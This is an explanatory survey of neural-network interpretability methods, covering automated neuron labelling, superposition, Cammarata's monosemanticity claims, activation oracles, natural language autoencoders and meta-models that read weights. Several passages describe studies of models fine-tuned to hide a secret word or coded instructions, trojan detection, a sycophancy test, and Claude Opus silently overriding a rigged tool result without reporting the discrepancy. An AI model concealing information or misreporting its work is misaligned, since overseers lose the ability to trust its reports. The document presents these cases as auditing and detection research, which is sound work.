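MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT presented in 2024, can describe what neurons in an image network do. It is a language model that can also process images, connected to tools for studying these networks. One tool finds the photographs that most activate a chosen neuron. Others generate an image from a description, edit an existing image, or describe what several images have in common. MAIA can also run any image through the network and get back the neuron's activation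 and the region of the image that the neuron responded to.

MAIA forms a hypothesis about the unit, writes a short program that calls the tools, reads the results, revises the hypothesis and repeats. If a unit's top photographs all show boats on water, MAIA could generate images of a boat on a trailer and an empty lake. A strong response to the lake and a weak one to the boat on the trailer would rule out the hypothesis that the unit detects boats. The same kind of intervention separated boats from water in the boat network, but here MAIA designs it.

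The team found that MAIA's descriptions predicted units' responses better than those of an earlier labelling method, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts. (The same group's FIND benchmark tests such agents on functions whose workings are known.)

MAIA also looked for failures in classifiers. One test used a network trained to identify dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units near the output and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs rather than the scenery. When the researchers retrained the last step of the classifier on those 22 alone, accuracy on pictures with different backgrounds rose from about 73% to 84%. Choosing 22 units by a standard statistical method, from the same biased pictures, helped much less, so MAIA's labels added information that the statistics of the training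 data didn't provide.

In another test, MAIA studied a classifier's score for a whole class. It found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black Labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. MAIA therefore found a fault and the inputs that trigger it, but not the computation inside the network that favours yellow fur.

MAIA's conclusions also depend on how well its tools work. If the image editor fails to remove the water, MAIA may misinterpret the next activation. Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes confirmed its first hypothesis when it shouldn't have, so a person still has to check its experiments.

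### Polysemanticity and superposition

A short label can also fail because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. In a small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to understand completely (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). The table shows a simple version in which two neurons store three features, A, B and C. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching value in that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

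| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A read back | B read back | C read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A single feature is recovered perfectly, but two present at once interfere, and each is recovered at half strength. The arrangement is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. It also means that neuron 1 has no simple label, because all three features affect it.

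Polysemantic neurons respond to more than one feature, and superposition is one possible cause. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes the two, since polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If a network stored "boat" as (1, 1) and "water" as (1, −1) in two neurons, both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

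If superposition is common, labelling single neurons is the wrong approach. Many researchers turned instead to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But a feature's label, like a neuron's, could leave out some of what activated it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature labelled "God" might also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

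### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual explanation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature here and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

Nick Cammarata helped to establish that reading in a 2020 paper, but rejected it on 15 October 2026, when he was at the startup Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that 4e:55 detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The neuron responds to cats and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, the Hindustan Times reports. The response to pool tables is evidence for the new label, because "cats and cars" would not have predicted it.

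The new label doesn't make the old one false, however. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Both descriptions would be useful to an engineer investigating why a classifier confused a cat with a car.

Cammarata blames the earlier confusion partly on tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program synthesise the image that activated it most. Leiphone's Chinese-language article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains that InceptionV1's training set contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. Cammarata's team constrained the program to follow activations that occur with real photographs. They also looked at what suppressed each neuron, and found that round shapes suppressed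 4e:55.

The team also re-examined a second classic case, a group of "dog neurons" that seemed to carry information about cars. They traced gradients through the network and cut connections, and concluded that the neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. That signal then feeds into separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cutting connections tests how the neurons affect the rest of the network, which a list of the images that activate them most can't show.

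Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining odd mixtures come from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron branches out during training from one thing to related things. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

According to Leiphone, he also tried to force superposition to appear by shrinking one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but still recognisable category, such as curves and rings at any angle, rather than a random mixture. This counts against the idea that a network with too few neurons will combine any features in one neuron, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the theory, superposition depends on sparse features, and curves appear somewhere in almost every photograph. A layer that detected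 rarer features might behave differently.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to the language model GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, so the V shapes and round shapes of 4e:55 count as two poles.

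The percentage of poles with one main function therefore can't be used as a percentage of neurons. If 90% of poles had one main function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main function in only 81% of neurons.

Comparing either result with the 1.7% from 2023 is even less safe. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like for like. The two figures come from different models, and the standard of success also changed, even for GPT-2 XL. In 2023, an explanation had to predict activations with a correlation above 0.7, whereas in 2026 Cammarata and his tools had to judge that a neuron had one main meaning. With 500 neurons, chance adds an uncertainty of only about 4 points to the 70%, so nearly all of the doubt comes from what counts as a meaning.

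Scoring the new labels with the 2023 procedure would make the comparison fairer. If "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars", it should lead to better predictions, including for weak activations.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic.

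The essay sets a generous standard. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with "a few grouped meanings". He argues that the meanings are grouped because they are similar from the network's point of view. That may be true, but a stricter reader could count each meaning separately.

*NeuronScope* (2026) shows that the number of meanings found in a neuron depends on how they are counted. Its language-model agents break a neuron's behaviour into single conditions that a test could refute, then group similar conditions into clusters. The system is designed to split meanings, and before its refinement step it listed about five per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata looked for one common theme per neuron and usually found one. Those audits covered different models, so the results don't directly contradict each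 other.

People who look hard enough can often find connections between unrelated things. In one of Cammarata's illustrations, which Leiphone retells, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is plausible, but with enough steps almost any two images could be related. To support such a path, a researcher would need evidence from the neuron's training history, such as whether the response to dogs appeared before the response to broccoli.

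As a simple control, researchers could also mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and present them to the examiner as if they came from one. If the examiner still found one main meaning in many of these fakes, the 90% figure would mean little. If it rejected nearly all of them, Nanda's objection would be much weaker.

Sometimes the search for a theme turns up a link that anyone can verify and that doesn't depend on defining the theme generously. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were encoded text, and when he decoded them, he found words containing "pr".

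Other critics doubt that knowing what individual neurons do would amount to understanding the network. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing the main job of most neurons doesn't explain how they work together to produce an output.

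Cammarata promised a companion paper with the technical details, which will also cover models as large as Kimi K3. In October, IBTimes UK described the paper as still to come. It seems not to have appeared by the revision on 30 October either, since HeadTopics still reported academics' warnings that the findings were unverified and had not been peer-reviewed. For now, the audits of language models are one team's preliminary estimates.

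### From a label to a fault

A label describes when a neuron is active, so even a perfect label doesn't show what the neuron's activity causes. Suppose a larger boat network has a neuron h that is 1 if a picture shows water and 0 if not, and the network computes x1 + 2·h − 1. A second network has the same neuron but computes x1 + 0·h − 0.5, because it uses h only for some other answer. "Water" is the right label in both networks and would get the same score, but the neuron causes a false yes only in the first.

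Cammarata similarly writes, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow. On this view, a neuron matters because of which signals it lets through and which it blocks.

The informal post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* tries to measure this effect directly. Its author ran two almost identical prompts through the language model Gemma-2-2B and gave each neuron the score:

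s = (a₂ − a₁) · ∂S/∂a

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and S is the output being studied. For two pictures that differ only in the water, the neuron h goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 2 in the first boat network and 0 in the second, so the scores are 2 and 0. The score identifies the faulty network without a label.

In Gemma, this ranking isolated a small set of neurons with a large influence on the next word, while activations alone usually revealed little. The author calls the results highly experimental. The score is only an estimate because the gradient can change with the activation, so an engineer would still have to alter the neuron and watch the output.

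In a more systematic study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. They used this result to build an automatic method for tracing circuits through neurons. The result suggests that an engineer may not need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to get a short list of neurons that might cause a fault. But even a small circuit can consist of neurons that have more than one meaning and are hard to label.

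Faults that involve several neurons are harder to find from labels. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Similarly, a network might wrongly report a boat only when its "water" and "dusk" neurons are both active, though neither label looks suspicious. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to check by hand.

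Labels are more useful once an engineer has an error to explain. Someone investigating the false boats could search the labels for "water", set each matching neuron to 0 and see whether the false yes disappears. That might take a few dozen tests instead of 307,200. The search could still miss the neuron responsible. Cammarata estimates that about 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or some 92,000, don't have one main meaning, and any of them might respond to water even if the word isn't in its label.

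## Can a model be trained to read another network's activations or weights?

Labels for single neurons miss whatever a network stores across many of them. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to take in a whole set of activations and describe it in words. Others have trained models on networks' weights. Such a model, or *reader*, learns its task from examples, so the source of those examples matters a great deal.

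### Inserting an activation into a question

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, with 4,096 activations per list in Llama-3.1-8B. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024, *LatentQA*) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about these lists in plain English.

To make training examples, *LatentQA* used a commercial language model to write instructions for the examined network, such as to act like a pirate, along with questions and answers about those instructions. The researchers recorded the network's activations as it processed conversations under the instructions, then trained the reader model to answer the questions from the activations. The paper's conference abstract calls these examples "pseudo-labeled". The answers describe the instructions, so a correct answer may depend on information that the activations don't contain.

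Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how an activation gets into the question. The question includes a placeholder, a question mark, for each activation. After the reader's second layer, a program adds the examined network's activation v to the reader's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), their lengths are 5 and 10, so the program shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which makes h′ (3, 9). This scaling lets the reader accept activations from different layers without further adjustment. The reader starts as a copy of the examined network, which probably helps because the two already represent concepts in similar ways.

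### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained readers, which they call *activation oracles*, on about a million examples. They combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In a third task, the reader predicted up to 20 fragments of text that came just before or after those whose activations it received. Any text can supply examples for this task, so nobody has to label them.

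One test used 20 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word either, and the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a Llama model had to follow coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

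In a test closer to diagnosis, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as risky investments, and gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers could usually identify the subject of the bad advice. It scored 2 out of 5, the same as when it used a specialised tool that needed tuning for each model. Higher scores required recognising that something was wrong with the model, which the program did not do on average with either tool.

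Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle often answers even when it has little information, and that its answers don't show the mechanism. An engineer who is told that a model "gives risky financial advice" still doesn't know which computation to change.

### Reading or guessing?

A reader is itself a language model, so its answers can draw on facts from its own training. If it can infer from the activations that the text mentions the United States, it can output "dollar" as the currency whether or not the examined network encodes that fact. Researchers call recovering the text from the activations *text inversion*.

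Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) tested this risk on facts that earlier papers had used, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. They trained a Llama reader with Pan and colleagues' method, and it answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an untrained copy of the model, got 38% right. But an ordinary copy of Llama also got 64% right when it received only the text and the question.

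They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64%. The reader may still have used more than the text, but its score on these questions is not evidence that it did.

To rule out both the text and general knowledge as sources of the reader's answers, the team fine-tuned networks on facts about invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the name. In the second, the team shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third it invented the countries, foods and games as well. The table shows how often the reader gave the right answer.

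| Facts that the examined network learned | Country | Favourite food | Favourite board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 72% | 19% | 42% |
| Shuffled among people | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reader evidently based its answers on the names. When given activations from the network that had learned the shuffled facts, it produced answers that matched the stereotypes better than they matched those facts.

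Li and colleagues also trained a reader on the invented facts. Its accuracy averaged about 24% when the examined network had learned them too and 27% when it had not, so what the network had learned made no visible difference. In the second case, a reader that reported only what the network had learned should have scored 0%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers came from guessing.

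More varied training helps somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with shuffled facts, and training on their full set of tasks raised accuracy on three open models from about 5% to 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The answers can't be inferred from the text or from stereotypes, so these results are evidence that the oracles read some information from the activations. Their accuracy is still low compared with that of the fine-tuned models themselves, which could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly.

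### Better questions for oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the guessing to the questions from LatentQA. If the activations often don't contain the answer, training rewards vague replies and guesses. They replaced these questions with ones based on the examined model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

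Replacing only those questions raised the oracle's score on the team's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, brought it to 0.435. The team calls the capability gains marginal, though the new oracle followed instructions better and was less vague.

Some earlier failures came from how researchers scored the answers. On one test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83, so an engineer could still use it to rank cases for inspection.

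Bauer and colleagues also asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it had activations from only the last fragment, and 2.10 when it had them from the last 50. The second score is still low, but it is higher than that of the text-only control, in which Qwen3-8B answered from the full text.

Repeated sampling can filter out some guesses. In the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it read a single fragment. The team took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. That left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct. Checking for agreement won't filter out a guess that the oracle makes every time, such as a stereotype about a name, so the invented people are still needed.

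Independent replication has had mixed success. Li and colleagues trained working readers with Pan and colleagues' method, but *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right description for most activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by scoring a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

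A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the examined model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a list of numbers. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because the gradient can't pass through a choice of words. For the open models, the training program samples several descriptions of each activation and raises the probability of those that lead to better reconstructions.

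This loss does not require the description to be readable English. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the description replaces the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

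To check whether the descriptions contained a code that only the reconstructor could read, the team paraphrased them, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Using the descriptions to find faults

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

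A second experiment is better evidence, because the edit didn't contain the answer. A user asked Opus for an odd number while hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change.

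Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method on a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned others.

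This clue from the reader led the team to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples. Retraining without those examples would test directly whether they caused the fault.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. The evidence for this mechanism came from attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how internal features affect an output.

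### False descriptions that fit

Natural language autoencoders often include false details. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. One description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals which did not appear in the text. Such a false detail can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject.

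*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the problem on 40 conversations. A scoring model rated the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The researchers then changed one, two or four claims in the true account to false ones, keeping the text fluent. The model rated the true account above these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others, which doesn't require every statement in it to be true.

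Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes. They found that general claims were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring positions in the text. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. These checks all concern claims about the text. A claim that the model "suspects" something cannot be checked against the text, so the researchers tested such claims by changing the situation. For example, when they made artificial test scenarios more realistic, the descriptions less often mentioned being tested.

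The risk of text inversion also remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track progress during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses stricter tests about things that the examined model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the paper also questions the model directly, in 32 phrasings.

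### From activations to weights

Activations show what a network does only on inputs that have been tried, so a fault with a rare trigger may never appear in them. The weights determine the network's response to every input, so a model trained to read them could, in principle, find the fault without the trigger.

A *meta-model* is trained to take other networks' weights as input. To build one, researchers train thousands of small networks, record some property of each, and train the meta-model to predict that property from the weights. Han and colleagues cite Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), who predicted networks' accuracy, as an early example. Predicted accuracy can show that a network performs poorly, but not where the fault is.

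Langosco and colleagues (2023) tried harder tasks, and *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes their work as a notable exception in the field. They trained meta-models to detect trojans, which are planted faults that activate when the input contains a particular trigger. They also used meta-models to recover programs that a compiler, Tracr, had turned into networks. A recovered program would explain how the network works, while trojan detection only shows whether a trojan is present.

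### Swapping two hidden units

A model that reads weights must handle *permutation symmetry*, which means that reordering a layer's units along with their connections doesn't change the outputs. For example, the boat network could have a hidden layer of two units between its inputs and its output. One unit would pass on the object, max(0, x1), and the other would pass on the background, max(0, x2). The output would add the first to twice the second and subtract 1, so the network would still compute x1 + 2·x2 − 1.

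| Version | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Weights to the output | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | x1 + 2·x2 − 1 |
| Units swapped with all their weights | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | x1 + 2·x2 − 1 |
| Only the incoming weights swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2·x1 + x2 − 1 |

Even with two units, the full swap changes both weight matrices. A layer of 32 units has 32! orders, and two such layers have (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰. A meta-model that treats the weights as a plain list would have to learn that all these orders describe the same network.

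The last version contains the same numbers as the original but computes a different function. It happens to classify all four boat pictures correctly. A reader that looked only at overall statistics, such as the average weight, couldn't tell the faulty network from the sound one.

One solution is to calculate a value for each hidden unit from the weights attached to it, then add the values, since a sum doesn't depend on order. In the boat network, multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives (1, 0)·1 + (0, 1)·2 = (1, 2). The swapped version, where the change is harmless, also gives (1, 2), while the last version, where the change matters, gives (2, 1). Real architectures replace the multiplication with learned functions and repeat the process through many layers.

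Atkinson describes three ways to handle the symmetry in practice:

- Graph neural networks treat each unit as a node and each weight as a connection, so the order of the units never enters the calculation. They tend to be slow and need a lot of memory.
- Other architectures apply the same learned numbers to every unit in a layer. They are more efficient, but someone usually has to redesign them for each new kind of examined network.
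- Data augmentation keeps an ordinary meta-model and trains it on many reordered copies of each network, all with the same label.

Some graph architectures also handle scaling. If you double the incoming weights of a unit like those in the boat network and halve its outgoing weight, the network's function doesn't change.

### What a meta-model learned from 60,000 networks

Atkinson tested data augmentation on image classifiers. Each classifier started as SqueezeNet, a small network already trained on ImageNet. Atkinson reset about 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights and retrained them so that the classifier recognised one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A meta-model with 400 million weights then had to predict the class from the retrained weights alone.

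At first, the meta-model's ten best guesses included the correct class for 47% of new networks. With up to 400 reordered copies of each network, this rose to 86.2%, and the first guess was correct 71.3% of the time. A random first guess would be correct 0.1% of the time, so the meta-model had found information about the class in the weights.

The meta-model did much worse on networks that recognised two classes instead of one. Its ten best guesses included at least one of the two classes for 56.0% of these networks, but both for only 8.1%. This small change in the task made the meta-model unreliable even though the networks had the same architecture and nearly the same training process.

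Atkinson also ran a *shuffled-weight control*, which scrambles the weights to test whether an examiner relies on the network's computation or only on superficial patterns. As in the last version of the boat network, Atkinson reordered units without moving all their weights to match, which should destroy the network's behaviour. A meta-model that relied only on the network's function should then have fallen to chance. Atkinson's meta-model stayed far above chance when one layer was scrambled, and its performance declined as Atkinson scrambled more. It was therefore using the arrangement of the weights to some extent, but also cruder statistics that survive scrambling.

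### Why large networks are harder

Atkinson's meta-model had about 1,000 times as many weights as it had to read. According to Atkinson, every paper up to 2024 had likewise applied a medium-sized model to a small or tiny one. Reversing that ratio is difficult. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of informal notes, calculates that Llama-3.1-8B can take in 131,072 tokens at once but has 8 billion weights. Even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, only 6.7% of the weights would fit.

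One way round this is to read only what fine-tuning changed. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, stores the change in a small set of extra weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite work that trains language models to describe the effects of such weights. This could help find a fault that fine-tuning introduced, but not one the original network already had.

Han and colleagues' 2026 survey divides the field into studying weights' symmetries, learning compact summaries of weights, and generating new ones. It lists scaling to large models as an open question. Much of the recent interest is in generation, which *Position* (2026) claims has already produced practical results. Generating weights that work well doesn't require explaining why they work, so progress in generation won't necessarily improve diagnosis.

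### Planted faults and natural ones

Labels are an even greater obstacle than size. A program can measure the accuracy of every network by testing it, but labelling faults requires someone to know what is wrong with thousands of networks. Researchers get these labels by planting the faults themselves or by training each network to follow a known rule. Atkinson sees a tension here, because anyone who could already find the true answer for ordinary networks would not need a meta-model.

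A meta-model can need many training examples even when the networks it reads follow simple rules. Atkinson trained networks with 5,000 weights to recognise either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of a's. The meta-model needed more than 100,000 of these networks to tell the two kinds apart well.

Planting a fault can also leave traces that natural faults lack. For example, if researchers add a trojan by training half of their networks for longer, the extra training might make those networks' weights slightly larger. A meta-model could then separate the two groups perfectly by weight size alone, without detecting the trojans themselves. It would miss a natural fault in a network with small weights and wrongly flag a sound network with large ones. The shuffled-weight control would expose this shortcut, because shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the weights and the meta-model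 would still score well. A more direct precaution is to give the sound networks the same amount of extra training on harmless data.

Models that read activations have a similar problem, because narrow fine-tuning can leave patterns that are unusually easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of their test models, up to 90% of the data in the secret-word test. They still warn that these models differ from their originals in only a few ways, while real training changes many behaviours at once.

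## What can a general language model tell from raw weights alone?

A meta-model can read weights only after training on thousands of networks with known properties. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) skipped that training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked in plain English what each network does. They called this approach *weight-space programming*.

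Two replications followed the same month. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day effort at the Alan Turing Institute with Astra and several other models. For *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) set the grading rules in advance and repeated all eight MIT experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks.

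### How a network becomes text

The MIT team prints each layer as a block of numbers. Each line belongs to one input and lists its weights to every unit in the next layer. The units' constants follow on a separate line. The version of the boat network with two hidden units would look roughly like this:

```
W1
1 0
0 1
b1
0 0
W2
1
2
b2
-1
```

The first line under W1 holds everything that the object x1 feeds into, and the second holds everything that the background x2 feeds into.

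Kundu found that writing a network's weights as text takes between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on the number format. At the lower rate, a game-playing network with 17,253 weights takes about 45,000 tokens, which a language model can read at once. A language model with 800 million weights would take about 2 billion tokens, which is too many. To examine large networks, a language model therefore needs code that looks up and multiplies weights for it.

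The table shows what Astra could use in each of the eight experiments.

| Experiment | Weights in the network | Code | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | no | no |
| 2. Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | no | no |
| 3. Name a language model's training language and copying heads | about 7 million | yes | no |
| 4. Repair a network that drives a car | 171,664 | no | no |
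| 5. Write networks that play small games | about 20,000 | no | no |
| 6. Write a network that plays Go | about 1.5 million | yes | up to 50 batches |
| 7. Find the sycophantic model in a pair | 270 million | yes | only in the second part |
| 8. Make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths | about 800 million | yes | up to 50 batches |

So Astra worked directly from a trained network's printed weights only in the experiments on games, shapes and the car. Honnibal (2026), who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, calls the MIT summary misleading for this reason in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. The summary uses the word "likewise" to link recognising a network "just by looking at the raw weights" to the improvement in maths, although the maths result needed Python and forward passes. Honnibal compares this to a magician who repeats one trick by several methods,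 so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the last.

### Right answers in three studies

The next table gives the number of correct answers in the reading experiments.

| Question | Astra, MIT | Astra, Turing | Opus 5.5, Turing | Opus 5.5, Kundu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which game? | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 15 |
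| Which training language? | 6 of 6 | – | – | 5 of 15 |
| Which model is sycophantic, from weights alone? | 0 of 4 | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 | – | – | 6 of 6 |

The MIT game networks play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a board of 10 by 10 cells. Each network receives several copies of the board, called channels, and each channel marks one kind of thing: the player's piece, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. Astra named all four games without being given a list of options, and its confidence in Breakout was 99%.

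When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer as a control, both models' accuracy fell to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was weaker at the task, answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%, so its occasional right answers on real networks are poor evidence that it can read weights.

Smaller models can do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a model that runs on a laptop to do one of the MIT tasks. Goworek and colleagues tried the same model 132 times, and it named the right game in 50 runs (38%). On shuffled weights, it was right in 17 of 116 runs (15%). The model got some information from the real weights, but a single correct answer from it is weak evidence that it can do the task.

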